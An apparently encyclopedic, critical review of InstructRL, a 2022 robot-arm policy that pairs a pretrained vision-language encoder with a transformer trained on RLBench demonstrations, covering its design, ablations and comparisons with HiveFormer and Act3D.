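# InstructRL: a robot policy built on a pretrained vision-language transformer

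## What InstructRL is and the problem it addresses

InstructRL is a method for training a robot arm to follow written instructions. Hao Liu, Lisa Lee, Kimin Lee and Pieter Abbeel published it as a preprint in October 2022. Liu and Abbeel were at the University of California, Berkeley, and Lisa Lee and Kimin Lee were at Google Research, with which Liu was also affiliated. InstructRL uses two neural networks. The first, already trained on millions of captioned images and on plain text, turns the robot's camera images and the instruction together into a single set of vectors. The second learns from recorded demonstrations to predict the robot's next move from those vectors. The group ran all its experiments in simulation.

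A robot arm is positioned over a table with three coloured buttons, and someone types "push the red button, then the green button". Using that sentence and images from a few cameras, the software must produce movements that press both buttons in the right order. To do so, it has to connect "red" and "green" with particular patches of pixels and interpret "then" as specifying the order. It also needs some record of its past, because halfway through the job the current image is a poor guide to which buttons the arm has already pressed.

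Roboticists call the function that chooses the movements a policy. Guhur, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Instruction-driven history-aware policies for robotic manipulations*, write it as

π(aₜ₊₁ | x₁…xₙ, o₁…oₜ, a₁…aₜ)

The policy predicts the next action from the instruction, the observations up to the current step and the actions so far. An action is eight numbers: three for the gripper's position, four for its rotation and one for whether it is open or closed. The policy predicts only macro-steps, the key moments at which the gripper opens or closes or the joints come almost to rest. A motion planner (a program that finds a path from one pose to another) computes the movements between them. An episode with hundreds of small movements therefore typically needs fewer than ten decisions from the policy. InstructRL uses the same scheme.

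An encoder is a network that converts words and pixels into numbers of a common kind so that a policy can use them. Training a good one takes far more images and text than a robotics laboratory can record, so researchers usually reuse an encoder that has been pretrained, meaning that it has already learned from large web collections through a general task such as filling in missing words. In InstructRL, the encoder and the policy are both transformers, the design behind most large language models. A transformer takes a sequence of vectors and updates each one by mixing in information from the others, in proportions that it computes from the vectors. The vectors can represent words, image patches or past actions, so transformers suit a problem that involves all three.

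InstructRL learns by behavioural cloning, although the "RL" in its name suggests reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. The policy sees recorded demonstrations and predicts the demonstrator's action at each step, and the training program adjusts the network to reduce the difference between the two. This is ordinary supervised learning. It uses no reward, and the arm does not need a long search for its first success. But the recordings contain only successful runs. A small error can take the arm into a situation that no demonstration covered, where the next prediction is likely to be worse. Guhur and colleagues suspect that errors building up in this way contribute to their own policy's poor results on tasks of more than ten macro-steps. Cloning also trains the network to match the demonstrator's movement regardless of which information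 it uses to do so. If the position of the buttons predicted the movement as well as the instruction did, training would not favour using the instruction.

*Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (Hu and Sadigh, 2023) uses the name "instructRL" for an unrelated method. Unlike the robot policy, that method involves reinforcement learning, and it uses a language model to guide a game-playing agent towards the conventions its human partner asked for.

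### RLBench

The group trained and tested its policies on RLBench, a simulated benchmark for robot manipulation. James, Ma and colleagues (2019) built it because laboratories were inventing their own tasks, which made results hard to compare and let a team whose method failed on a hard task report an easier one. RLBench simulates a Franka Emika Panda, an arm with seven joints, on a wooden table, with a stereo camera over its shoulder and another camera at its wrist. The first release had 100 tasks, from touching a target to opening an oven and putting a tray in it.

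Descriptions of InstructRL use three terms from RLBench: task, variation and episode. "Push buttons" is a task. Pushing red then green is one variation of that task, and pushing green then red is another. An episode is a single run of a variation, with the buttons in new positions. James and colleagues added variations because the boundaries between tasks are subjective. Picking up an apple and picking up a banana could be two tasks, or one task of picking up some object X, so they grouped such similar cases as variations of one task. A policy that succeeds on a new variation has therefore handled a new colour, object or order, but has not necessarily learned a new skill.

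RLBench generates written descriptions of each variation from templates. The button task has three sentence templates with slots for the colours. The template for putting groceries away is "pick up the OBJECT and place it in the cupboard", with nine possible items. Excluding function words, the whole benchmark uses a little over a hundred different words. Its language is more regular and narrower than what people would type.

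Some tasks depend on the instruction more than others. Taking the lid off a saucepan has only one variation, so a policy trained on that task alone loses nothing by ignoring the words. The public code, in haoliuhl's *InstructRL* repository on GitHub, includes a sample command for training on a task called "reach target". It passes the same sentence, "moving to one of the spheres", for the entire run, so the instruction cannot help the network distinguish one episode from another. In the button task, the same three buttons can be pressed red then green or green then red, and only the instruction specifies which order the person wants. Guhur and colleagues chose this task for their tests on new instructions, and Liu, Lee, Lee and Abbeel later used it too.

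RLBench can easily generate as many demonstrations as a user wants, because each task's designer places a series of waypoints in the scene and a motion planner computes a path through them. Work around InstructRL customarily uses 100 per task. Each episode is scored as a success or a failure, with no partial credit. The saucepan task, for example, succeeds only if a sensor detects the lid and the gripper is holding it. In a task that requires pushing a red button and a green one, an arm that pushes only the red button scores the same as an arm that never moves. Papers report the success rate, the share of test episodes that meet the task's success condition; Guhur and colleagues ran 500 new episodes for each task. RLBench also gives a reward of +1 on success, for researchers who want to use reinforcement learning.

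By 2022 the benchmark had grown to 106 tasks. Guhur and colleagues had trouble generating demonstrations for 32 of them because of faults in the scripts and the motion planner. They sorted the other 74 into nine groups by their main difficulty, such as tool use, precise handling or objects that block a camera's view. They also changed the planner so that it tries up to ten times to find a path. Liu, Lee, Lee and Abbeel used the same 74 tasks, nine groups and modified simulator, so their policy can be compared fairly closely with Guhur and colleagues'.

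### The case against earlier encoders

HiveFormer, a policy that appeared a month before InstructRL, was its main rival. It encodes the instruction with a pretrained text encoder, processes views from three cameras with a small image network trained from scratch, and uses a transformer to relate the words, views and earlier steps.

The group also refers to two older systems in its argument or comparisons. *CLIPort* (2021), by Mohit Shridhar, Lucas Manuelli and Dieter Fox, is a policy for picking up and placing objects on a tabletop. It combines a pretrained image-and-text model, which recognises what an instruction refers to, with a second network that works out exactly where to grip. Its simulated tests used a different benchmark, Ravens. *Auto-λ* (2022), by Shikun Liu, James and colleagues, is a method for training one network on many tasks at once. It weights each task's error and keeps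 adjusting the weights to reduce the error on other batches of data. In its robot experiment, on ten RLBench tasks, the network received a learned code for each task and no language.

Liu, Lee, Lee and Abbeel object first to encoders trained only on text, such as the language model BERT. Such an encoder can learn that "red" and "green" are both colours and appear in similar sentences, but not what either looks like, so the robot has to learn the connection between each word and its appearance from demonstrations. An experiment by Guhur and colleagues supports this objection. When they replaced HiveFormer's usual text encoder with BERT, success on button sequences absent from training fell from 86.3 to 40.2 per cent.

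The usual text encoder in HiveFormer comes from CLIP, a model that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained at OpenAI. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. During training it receives a batch of N images with their N captions and learns to make the vectors of the N true pairs similar and those of the N² − N false pairs dissimilar. CLIP's text encoder therefore does learn about colour as something visible. The training set was 400 million pairs that Radford and colleagues collected from the web. (The InstructRL preprint wrongly gives it as YFCC100M, a public collection of 100 million photos, which makes CLIP's pretraining look much smaller than it was.)

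The group objects to CLIP because it encodes the image and the sentence separately, then only compares the two results. That comparison is enough to judge whether a caption fits a photo, but a robot needs to know which part of the picture "the green button" refers to, so someone has to design another network to combine the two encoders' outputs. *CLIPort*, for example, multiplies the sentence vector into the image features at three successive layers, then adds cross-links from the separate network that handles position. Five months before InstructRL, three of its four authors, with Xinyang Geng and others, had argued in *Multimodal Masked Autoencoders Learn Transferable Representations* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) that separate encoders hinder a joint understanding of image and text. They added that CLIP's training method can only use images that come with captions, which rules out the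 much larger stock of ordinary text.

The remaining complaint about CLIP is that it accepts only short text. Radford and colleagues capped its text input at 76 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) to save computation, and a detailed, step-by-step instruction can easily exceed that. RLBench's own instructions are much shorter. For example, "push the red button, then the green button" is eight words long. The cap matters only for the longer instructions that Liu, Lee, Lee and Abbeel generated themselves, which ran to as many as 256 tokens.

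To address all three complaints, InstructRL uses one encoder for both images and text, the multimodal masked autoencoder (M3AE) that Geng and colleagues had introduced. M3AE processes image patches and words as a single sequence, and its pretraining data included text without images.

This argument fits some earlier policies better than others. It applies to CLIPort, but only as an objection to the effort of designing the two-stream architecture, which worked on CLIPort's own benchmark. It fits HiveFormer less well. HiveFormer's text encoder comes from CLIP rather than a language-only model such as BERT, because Guhur and colleagues found that CLIP distinguishes colours better. HiveFormer also keeps a separate vector for each word instead of compressing the instruction into one. Guhur and colleagues tried averaging the word vectors, but instructions with the same actions in different orders,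 such as red then green and green then red, came out almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 (1 means the same direction). HiveFormer's image network is not pretrained, however, so a gap between HiveFormer and InstructRL could come from better vision as easily as from joint encoding.

There was also some evidence that joint encoding has a drawback. When Geng and colleagues compared their model with a version of CLIP pretrained on the same captioned images, CLIP's features classified photographs more accurately (69.0 per cent against 61.3). Classifying a photograph requires no instruction, so the result does not refute the case for joint encoding, but it does mean that the benefit for a robot had to be shown by experiment.

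## How the model turns an instruction and images into an action

At each macro-step, InstructRL takes the instruction, three colour images of the scene and four numbers, and outputs one pose for the gripper to reach next. In *Instruction-Following Agents with Jointly Pre-Trained Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2022), the images are 256 by 256 pixels and come from one camera on the robot's wrist and one at each shoulder. The four numbers are the gripper's state (open or closed), the positions of its left and right fingers, and the current time step.

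The inputs contain no depth measurements, so InstructRL has to infer distances from flat images. HiveFormer does use depth, in the form of point clouds, which record the 3D positions of visible surfaces. Liu and colleagues accept that point clouds could raise success rates on RLBench, but left them out so that the method would transfer more easily to other settings. The four numbers also omit the gripper's position, so the model has to infer it from the images or from the previous action, a pose the arm has just reached.

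### Pretraining the encoder

Geng and colleagues pretrained M3AE to restore missing parts of images and their captions. They split each caption into tokens and each image into square patches, put both into one sequence, and then removed a random 75 per cent of the patches and 75 per cent of the tokens.

The encoder receives only the surviving pieces. It converts each piece into a vector, adds a code for its position and another for its type (image or text), and passes the whole set through a stack of transformer blocks. A second, smaller transformer, the decoder, takes the encoder's output along with a placeholder for every gap. For a missing patch it predicts the pixel values, and for a missing token it gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The training error is

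L = L_image + 0.5 · L_text

where L_image is the mean squared error on the missing pixels and L_text is the cross-entropy on the missing tokens, meaning the average of −log p, with p the probability given to the correct token. Training adjusts both networks to reduce L. InstructRL keeps the encoder and has no use for the decoder.

This exercise can link words to the appearance of the things they name. If the words "red" and "bus" are hidden from a caption, the visible image patches may be the best clue to them. BERT's designers hid only 15 per cent of its text, because a language model can use only the remaining words to predict the missing ones. Geng and colleagues hid 75 per cent of each image when training M3AE and tried several proportions for the text. Hiding 75 per cent of the text produced the best features for classifying photographs. They hypothesise that hiding so many words forces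 the network to use the image. They also plotted how strongly the encoder drew on each patch when processing individual words, and in their examples it drew on the patches that showed the object the word named.

Accounts of M3AE's training data differ. Geng and colleagues used Conceptual 12M (CC12M), a collection of about 12 million captioned images from the web. In their appendix, Liu and colleagues also list two other image collections, RedCaps and 15 million items from YFCC100M, plus the text of Wikipedia and a large set of books. Elsewhere in the same appendix, they mention only CC12M and a text corpus, and they state that they used the official M3AE weights. The code in Geng, Liu and colleagues' *m3ae* repository can train on plain text, but according to its README, the available weights were trained only on CC12M, for 50 passes. If InstructRL used those weights, its encoder was not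 trained on text without images, and one of the group's arguments against CLIP does not apply to the model they tested.

### From images and words to vectors

InstructRL cuts each 256 × 256 pixel camera image into 256 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. The instruction "push the red button, then the green button" adds about nine tokens, one for each word and one for the comma. The encoder receives the patches and tokens together in one sequence, this time with none hidden. In every block, the vector for "green" can take in information from the green patches, and the patch vectors can take in information from the words. Liu and colleagues call this joint encoding.

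The encoder runs three times per step, once for each camera, with the same instruction each time. It therefore combines each view with the instruction separately, and the policy later combines the three views.

InstructRL then averages the 265 vectors into one. It does this for every layer of the encoder and joins the averages end to end:

h = [ō₁ ; ō₂ ; … ; ō_L]

Here ōᵢ is the average at layer i and L is the number of layers. The default encoder, ViT-B/16, has 12 layers with vectors of 768 numbers, so h should have 12 × 768 = 9,216 numbers. Each h represents one camera's view together with the instruction.

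Averaging is risky for a robot that needs to know exactly where a button is, because the policy never receives the patches separately. Each patch's vector carries a code for its position, so the average can keep some information about location. The words make up only 9 of the 265 vectors, or about 3 per cent of the average, and affect it mainly through the changes they have already made to the patch vectors. When Guhur and colleagues tried averaging for HiveFormer, it blurred the order of the colours. They averaged the output of a text encoder, without any image, so their finding does not apply directly to InstructRL, but InstructRL could have the same problem.

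### The policy and its four-step memory

The policy receives eight vectors for each step: three for the camera views, four for the gripper and time readings, and one for the action. A simple learned projection turns each reading into a vector of its own, and another does the same for the action. With K cameras the count is K + 5. By default the policy works with four steps at once, so it processes

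4 × (3 + 5) = 32 vectors.

When the policy is choosing an action, one of the 32 places is empty because it is reserved for that action.

The policy is also a transformer, but unlike the encoder, it starts from random weights and learns only from demonstrations. It relates the camera views to one another and the current timestep to recent ones. haoliuhl's code includes three sizes of the policy.

The policy keeps track of only the last four steps, although Liu and colleagues write in their abstract that it "keeps track of the full history of observations and actions". If pressing a button takes two macro-steps, one to move above it and one to push down, then pressing three buttons takes six. When the policy chooses the sixth step, its window no longer includes step two, the push on the first button. The time reading partly makes up for this. RLBench's demonstrations follow scripted waypoints,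 so the sixth step of a three-button episode usually has the same purpose, and a policy that receives the step number can often act without a record of earlier steps. The step number would help less if the arm missed a button and had to try again.

### The action and the training error

The policy's output is the eight-number action:

a = (x, y, z, q₀, q₁, q₂, q₃, g)

The position (x, y, z) is relative to the robot's base, and g is the gripper's open-or-closed state. The four rotation numbers form a quaternion, which represents a turn by angle θ about a unit vector u as the three components of u · sin(θ/2) and the number cos(θ/2). These four numbers describe only three degrees of freedom, so the group calls this a seven-degree-of-freedom action although it has eight numbers.

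The motion planner then moves the arm to the target pose, and the policy predicts the next action using new camera images. An episode can therefore fail because of an error in either the motion planning or the policy's predictions.

In training, the program compares each predicted action a_t with the demonstrated action a_t* and minimises

ℒ = (1/|B|) · Σ_{δ∈B} Σ_{t≤T} MSE(a_t, a_t*)

B is a batch of demonstrations, δ is one of them, T is its number of macro-steps, and MSE is the mean of the squared differences between the two actions' numbers. The formula gives the eight numbers equal weight, although they measure different things. RLBench gives positions in metres, so an error of one centimetre, enough to miss a small object, adds 0.01² = 0.0001 to the sum of squares, while a gripper value of 0.5 instead of 1 adds 0.25. The quaternions q and −q describe the same rotation but are as far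 apart as two quaternions of length 1 can be, so the formula will penalise correct rotations unless the demonstrations use one sign consistently.

Squared error also works badly when several different actions are right. Suppose that half the demonstrations grip a cup by the left edge of its rim, at position l, and half by the right edge, at r, in scenes that otherwise look the same. The average error for a prediction a is

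½(a − l)² + ½(a − r)²

which is smallest at a = (l + r)/2, the middle of the cup, where there is nothing to grip. Liu and colleagues list five tasks of this kind among their 74, including picking up a cup, turning a tap and stacking cups. Scripted demonstrations make the problem milder than human ones would, since a script tends to grip an object in the same place each time. The public code has a remedy as well: besides continuous actions, it supports discretized ones. A policy of that type divides the range of each number into intervals and gives each interval a probability, so it can rate left and right as equally likely and then choose one. The preprint's formula is for the continuous version.

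The group trained every model for 100,000 updates with batches of 512 four-step sequences, or 51.2 million sequences in total. A single task has 100 demonstrations, usually of fewer than ten macro-steps, so a policy trained on one task processes each sequence more than 50,000 times. A network can memorise its examples with this much repetition. The group randomly changed the images' colours, a common precaution against memorisation.

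Neither the preprint nor the code's README specifies whether this training changed only the policy or the encoder as well. The README does describe the procedure as "training a policy transformer using pretrained multimodal MAE encoding", which suggests that the encoder stayed fixed. *Guide Your Agent with Adaptive Multimodal Rewards* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2023), which shares three of InstructRL's four authors, built on the same code and used InstructRL as a baseline. It kept M3AE fixed and trained a small two-layer network attached to its end, because this improved both the baseline and the new method. The idea for the added network came from other research, so its use there does not establish what the original did. The uncertainty affects how to interpret InstructRL's results, because if the encoder also learned from the demonstrations, some of its ability to tell a red button from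 a green one may come from RLBench rather than pretraining.

### Tests of the design

Liu and colleagues tested three of their design choices on 14 of the harder RLBench tasks, such as closing a jar, sorting shapes and stacking cups. They report the average success rate over all 14.

The test of joint encoding matters most for the researchers' argument. They compared InstructRL with a version that runs M3AE separately on the image and the instruction, then concatenates the results. Another version used FiLM, a technique in which the instruction rescales and shifts the image features layer by layer. They concluded that a joint representation is "critical for performance", though their text does not give the size of the difference. Comparing the joint and concatenated versions is a cleaner test than a comparison with CLIP, because both versions start from the same pretrained network. The test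 is still not perfectly even, because M3AE learned mostly or entirely from images with captions. An image or a sentence on its own is therefore less familiar input, which could lower the concatenated version's score for reasons unrelated to robots.

It is also somewhat unclear which version later researchers tested. Kim and colleagues say their InstructRL baseline concatenates "static text representations" with visual ones. This fits the concatenated version better than the default, which encodes the words and image jointly, so the vectors for the words change with the image.

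Memory of earlier steps helped less than the abstract's emphasis on history suggests. The policy succeeded in 55.1 per cent of episodes with only the current step, 56.2 per cent with two steps, 58.1 per cent with four and 60.3 per cent with eight. If each task had the usual 500 test episodes, chance in the episodes alone would give each average a standard error of about 0.6 points. The rise from one step to eight is well beyond that, but the difference between one step and two is not. The figures don't show how much results vary between training runs. Success was still rising at eight steps, but the group chose four as the default to save computation, since eight made training on one task take about 20 per cent longer. Without memory, the policy did only three points worse than the default, so most of what these tasks require must be available from the current images, the instruction and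 the step number.

For the remaining test, the group changed which of the encoder's layers supply the policy's input:

| Encoder layers used | Average success |
|---|---|
| Last layer | 47.1% |
| Second-to-last layer | 46.3% |
| First eight layers | 45.1% |
| Last eight layers | 48.4% |
| All 24 layers | 51.4% |

Using every layer scored 4.3 points higher than using only the last one. Some of that gain may come from the policy having a longer input vector and more weights to train. Length cannot explain the whole gain, because the first eight layers together make a vector eight times as long as the last layer's and scored lower. Early layers probably help because they stay closer to the raw image and keep details of position that later layers lose. The first eight layers did nearly as well as the last one, which fits this explanation.

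The results of the memory and layer tests are inconsistent. The default InstructRL uses four steps and all layers, so it should appear in both tests, on the same 14 tasks. But it scores 58.1 per cent in the memory test and 51.4 per cent in the layer test, a difference of 6.7 points, which is larger than any effect measured in either test. The number of layers is also puzzling. Liu and colleagues state that they used ViT-B/16, which has 12 layers, unless they specify otherwise. The next size up, ViT-L/16, has 24. They found that larger encoders improved InstructRL, so if the layer test used ViT-L/16, its score should have been higher, but it was lower. The two tests probably differed in training or evaluation in some unreported way, though comparisons within each test may still hold.

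## Success rates on RLBench and how later methods compared

InstructRL succeeded in about 73 per cent of test episodes on the 74 RLBench tasks selected by Guhur and colleagues, compared with 65.4 per cent for HiveFormer and 44.0 per cent for Auto-λ. Liu and colleagues show the result as a chart in *Instruction-Following Agents with Multimodal Transformer* (2022), a retitled version of their preprint. The 73 per cent figure is inferred from *Act3D* (Gervet, Xian and colleagues, 2023), which reported 83 per cent for its own policy and put that ten points above InstructRL, the previous best.

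For these single-task results, the researchers trained a separate copy of the policy on 100 demonstrations of each task and tested it in 500 new episodes. InstructRL matched or beat the other methods in all nine groups of tasks.

The task groups vary widely in difficulty. HiveFormer succeeded in 84.2 per cent of episodes on tasks that don't require turning the gripper, but in only 16.9 per cent on the four tasks with more than ten macro-steps, such as taking shoes out of a box. Some failures also come from the motion planner. Gervet and colleagues found that nearly straight movements between a few key poses work badly for doors, fridges and ovens, because these have parts that swing in an arc. InstructRL depends on the same kind of planner.

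The most detailed comparison in *Instruction-Following Agents with Multimodal Transformer* covers ten tasks that the Auto-λ researchers had used first. These are single-task success rates, in per cent:

| Task | Auto-λ | HiveFormer | CLIP-RL | InstructRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and lift | 82 | 92.2 | 80.4 | 97.8 |
| Pick up cup | 72 | 77.1 | 72.4 | 84.5 |
| Push button | 95 | 99.6 | 95.2 | 99.5 |
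| Put knife on board | 36 | 69.7 | 72.1 | 84.5 |
| Put money in safe | 31 | 96.2 | 62.1 | 98.7 |
| Reach target | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Slide block | 36 | 95.4 | 56.8 | 97.5 |
| Stack wine | 23 | 81.9 | 56.5 | 93.2 |
| Take money from safe | 38 | 82.1 | 69.1 | 89.8 |
| Take umbrella from stand | 37 | 90.1 | 78.8 | 92.9 |
| Average | 55.0 | 88.4 | 74.3 | 93.8 |

HiveFormer averaged 88.4 per cent on these ten tasks and 65.4 per cent on the 74, which suggests that the ten are easier than most. Nearly half of InstructRL's lead over HiveFormer comes from the knife and wine bottle tasks. The methods differ little on pushing a button and reaching a target, since even Auto-λ scored 95 per cent or more on both.

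The Auto-λ column understates that method, because 55 per cent is its score after training on one task at a time, when it has no task weights to adjust. Guhur and colleagues also list scores after training on all ten tasks together, which are 69.3 per cent for Auto-λ and 83.3 per cent for HiveFormer.

Liu and colleagues also trained policies on many tasks at once. With all 74 tasks, InstructRL beat CLIP-RL, their own comparison model, in most of the nine groups. They did not include HiveFormer, InstructRL's main rival, in that test. HiveFormer's published multi-task score covers only the ten tasks above, so it is unclear how the two would have compared on all 74.

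### Fewer demonstrations and larger encoders

Recording 100 demonstrations on a real arm takes a lot of human time. Kim and colleagues later cited the cost of collecting diverse demonstrations as a reason for developing their own method. To test InstructRL with less data, the InstructRL group picked eight tasks at random and trained on ten demonstrations of each. InstructRL then opened a drawer in 81 per cent of episodes, compared with 52 per cent for HiveFormer with ten demonstrations and 86 per cent with 100. In stacking blocks, InstructRL scored 32 per cent with ten demonstrations, about the same as HiveFormer's 31 per cent with 100.

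The group hypothesizes that pretraining the encoder reduces the need for demonstrations. This is plausible, because a policy that starts with useful image features has less to learn. But the experiment compares two quite different designs. A version of InstructRL with an untrained encoder would have tested the hypothesis more directly.

The experiment on encoder size included an encoder trained from scratch. The group kept the policy the same size, trained it on 14 tasks together, and tried four encoders called B/32, B/16, L/16 and H/16. The letters stand for base, large and huge networks, and the numbers are the width of an image patch in pixels. InstructRL's success rate rose with larger encoders, but the encoder trained from scratch gained nothing from extra size. It tended to fit the few demonstrations too closely to do well in new episodes, and the group needed strong weight decay (a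 penalty on large weights) to prevent this. This is better evidence for pretraining than the comparison with HiveFormer, because the policy stayed the same and the main difference was how the encoder was trained.

The group also concluded that InstructRL "shows better scalability" than CLIP-RL, but the evidence for this is thin. It tested CLIP-RL only with B/32 and B/16, saying that OpenAI had not released L/16 or H/16 versions of CLIP. B/32 and B/16 are essentially the same network, except that B/16 uses patches half as wide and so divides an image into four times as many. Comparing CLIP-RL's two results therefore measures the benefit of finer detail and provides little evidence about the effect of a larger network. OpenAI had released a large CLIP model with 14-pixel patches earlier in 2022, which would have allowed a closer comparison.

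### How even the comparisons were

For the main comparisons, the group copied HiveFormer's scores from Guhur and colleagues' paper instead of retraining the model. The tasks and the number of demonstrations match, but much else differs. HiveFormer had depth measurements and a map marking the gripper's position in each view, and InstructRL had neither. Depth helped HiveFormer somewhat, as adding point clouds to a simpler version of the model raised the ten-task average from 73.1 to 77.1 per cent.

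Other differences favoured InstructRL. Its images were 256 pixels wide, compared with 128 for HiveFormer, so each view had four times as many pixels. InstructRL also processed far more steps in training. Both models received 100,000 updates, but HiveFormer processed 32 demonstrations per update, or 3.2 million in total. A demonstration typically has fewer than ten macro-steps, so this is under 32 million steps, compared with about 205 million in InstructRL's 51.2 million four-step sequences. The extra training may not have helped much, because it repeated the same 100 demonstrations per task, but nobody tested this by training HiveFormer for as long.

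The two groups may also have run the single-task test differently. Guhur and colleagues trained and tested each policy on a single variation of its task. Liu and colleagues write that they used the same setup, but also that the variation changed at random between episodes. If it did, InstructRL's test was harder than HiveFormer's, which makes its lead more impressive.

Luck in the test episodes cannot explain the lead on the ten tasks. If pᵢ is the success rate on task i, the standard error of a ten-task average over 500 episodes per task is

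SE = (1/10) · √( Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / 500 )

This gives 0.33 percentage points for InstructRL, 0.43 for HiveFormer, and about 0.54 for the difference between them. The actual difference is 5.4 points, ten times as large.

Luck in training is harder to rule out, because a network trained twice on the same data can end up with noticeably different success rates, and the tables for InstructRL give no spread over repeated runs. The default model's scores also differ between the memory and layer tests, which is a reason for caution. However, every row of the ten-task table comes from a separately trained policy, and InstructRL was ahead of HiveFormer on eight tasks, level on one, and behind by a tenth of a point on one. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this favourable to InstructRL would occur about 2 per cent of the time. The lead is therefore probably real, but its cause could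 be pretraining, sharper images, longer training or some mixture of these.

CLIP-RL is the more controlled comparison because it used the same training settings and encoder size as InstructRL. InstructRL's average success rate was 19.5 points higher. CLIP's training set had over thirty times as many captioned images as the one used for the public M3AE weights, so a lack of pretraining data does not explain CLIP-RL's weaker results. The shared settings could still have put CLIP-RL at a disadvantage if the researchers chose them to suit InstructRL.

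Another result suggests that CLIP-RL made poor use of CLIP. The simplest model that Guhur and colleagues tested used only the current views and a small image network trained from scratch, and it averaged 72.9 per cent on the same ten tasks. CLIP-RL, with its pretrained encoder and four-step memory, averaged 74.3 per cent, only 1.4 points higher, which makes it a weak baseline.

### Publication and code

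The group posted four versions of the preprint between October 2022 and March 2023, and changed the end of the title from "Jointly Pre-Trained Vision-Language Models" to "Multimodal Transformer". A bibliographic index lists the work as a submission to ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference, and the last version is marked as under review. There is no known peer-reviewed version.

Other researchers can check part of the work with the public code. haoliuhl's repository has programs for training InstructRL, CLIP-RL and a policy with no pretrained encoder, each with or without instructions. It also has an example script for collecting demonstrations and job scripts for training on nearly 100 tasks. But it supports only the base-size M3AE encoder, so anyone who wants to repeat the experiment with larger encoders has to add that support first. According to the README, larger encoders are "coming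 soon" and the group's preprocessed demonstrations "will be released soon". Both notices were still there in February 2026, when the repository had five commits and no packaged releases.

The README's sample commands do not match the published settings either. The training command uses batches of 2,048 instead of 512 and a lower learning rate. It gives the policy a window of four steps, while the matching evaluation command sets the window to one. These may only be examples, but a newcomer has to guess which settings produced the published scores. Few people seem to have built on the code directly. In February 2025, haoliuhl's repository had 52 stars (users' bookmarks) and five forks (copies for further development).

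### Act3D and the return of depth

Other researchers soon used InstructRL's score as a baseline. Gervet and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University trained their policy, Act3D, under the same single-task conditions, with three cameras and 100 demonstrations per task. Act3D beat InstructRL in all nine task groups. With only ten demonstrations per task, it was competitive with InstructRL trained on 100.

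Act3D handles position very differently. It uses a pretrained image network to produce a grid of features for each camera view, then uses depth readings to give each feature a location in the room. To choose the gripper's next position, it scores candidate points throughout a workspace about a metre across, then a new set inside a ball 16 centimetres wide around the best candidate, and then a final set inside a ball 4 centimetres wide. It picks the highest-scoring point.

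Act3D scores points, so its features stay attached to their locations and it can pick one of several equally good grips. This avoids two weaknesses of InstructRL, which come from averaging features and training with squared error.

Gervet and colleagues attribute Act3D's lead to reasoning directly in three dimensions, and their experiments give this some support. On five tasks, Act3D succeeded in 98.1 per cent of episodes when it used the relative positions of points, and in 55.4 per cent when it used absolute coordinates. However, they did not test a version without depth. Act3D also differs from InstructRL in its encoder, its training and its way of choosing a position, so the ten-point gap reflects all of these differences together.

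The Act3D paper also reports a test in which the cameras were moved between training and testing. Act3D's success rate fell to 74.2 per cent and HiveFormer's to 20.4. The paper concludes that Act3D copes better with new camera positions than both HiveFormer and InstructRL, although InstructRL was not tested. The conclusion probably holds for InstructRL, which has to learn how pixels in fixed views correspond to coordinates and has no depth readings to correct it when a camera moves. The paper also includes InstructRL among the policies that need "many thousands of demonstrations" to learn spatial reasoning, which seems too broad because InstructRL's single-task policies had 100 each.

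Act3D's success with CLIP's separate image and text networks, both kept frozen, is the most awkward result for InstructRL. Liu and colleagues had argued that encoding images and words separately holds a robot back, and CLIP-RL's low scores appeared to support them. Act3D's results suggest that CLIP-RL scored poorly largely because of how the group used CLIP's features. The comparison is loose because the two policies use different CLIP image networks, but joint encoding is clearly not necessary for a high score on these tasks.

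Act3D supports the broader case for learning from captioned images. In tests by Gervet and colleagues, a single policy trained on 18 tasks succeeded in 65.1 per cent of episodes when it used CLIP's image network, and in 53.4 per cent when it used the same type of network pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with category labels.

Those 18 tasks, with 249 variations, come from Perceiver-Actor (PerAct), a 2022 policy that divides the workspace into small cubes and predicts which cube the gripper should move to. Act3D beat PerAct by 22 points on them. InstructRL has no score on this test, but the 18 tasks include all 14 of the harder tasks used in its design experiments. InstructRL averaged 51.4 and 58.1 per cent on those 14, compared with about 43 per cent for PerAct on all 18. Because the task sets and training conditions differed, these averages do not show which policy was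 better.

HiveFormer and Act3D also ran on real robots, unlike InstructRL. After training in simulation and on 100 real demonstrations, HiveFormer pressed buttons correctly in 92.2 per cent of trials on variations seen in training. Act3D learned eight real tasks from 10 to 15 demonstrations each, with a single camera, and succeeded in 60 of 80 trials. Inaccurate depth readings were a major cause of its failures, which gives some support to Liu and colleagues' decision not to use depth, though it is unknown whether InstructRL would have transferred better.

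### Vision-language-action models

Many later robot policies are vision-language-action models, which adapt a large pretrained model to produce robot movements. *RoboTron Mani* (Yan, 2025) describes how such models learn first from internet-scale data and then from robot data. InstructRL followed the same broad order in 2022, learning first from captioned images and then from demonstrations. Like InstructRL, some of the newer models use a pretrained vision-language model to interpret the scene and a separate network to choose the action.

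InstructRL and newer vision-language-action models differ most in their robot data. InstructRL learned from scripted demonstrations by one simulated arm, while newer models can draw on collections such as Open X-Embodiment, which combines many datasets of images, instructions and robot actions. Developers also commonly train the large model itself on robot data, whereas InstructRL probably kept its encoder fixed and trained only the policy. Even with much more data, the newer models usually need additional training to control a new robot. Their similarities to InstructRL do not show that it influenced them, since several groups were combining pretrained vision-language models with robot policies at about the same time.

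## How well the model uses instructions, including new ones

Liu and colleagues claim that InstructRL succeeds far more often with instructions than without them, that it can follow instructions it was not trained on, and that it does better when instructions are longer and more detailed. The second claim has the best support.

### Training without instructions

The group trained policies with and without instructions on the ten tasks of its main comparison. InstructRL's average success rate was 93.8 per cent with instructions and 59.4 per cent without, while CLIP-RL's was 74.3 per cent with instructions and 58.5 per cent without. Nearly all of InstructRL's lead over CLIP-RL therefore depended on the instructions.

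The scores on individual tasks make it doubtful that this gain comes from following instructions. RLBench has only one variation of the wine task, so its instruction, "stack wine bottle", never distinguishes one episode from another. Yet leaving it out cut success from 93.2 per cent to 29.5. In "reach target", the arm has to touch a sphere of a particular colour, which differs across RLBench's 20 variations of the task. Leaving out the instruction should have done the most harm here, but success only fell from 100 per cent to 98.7.

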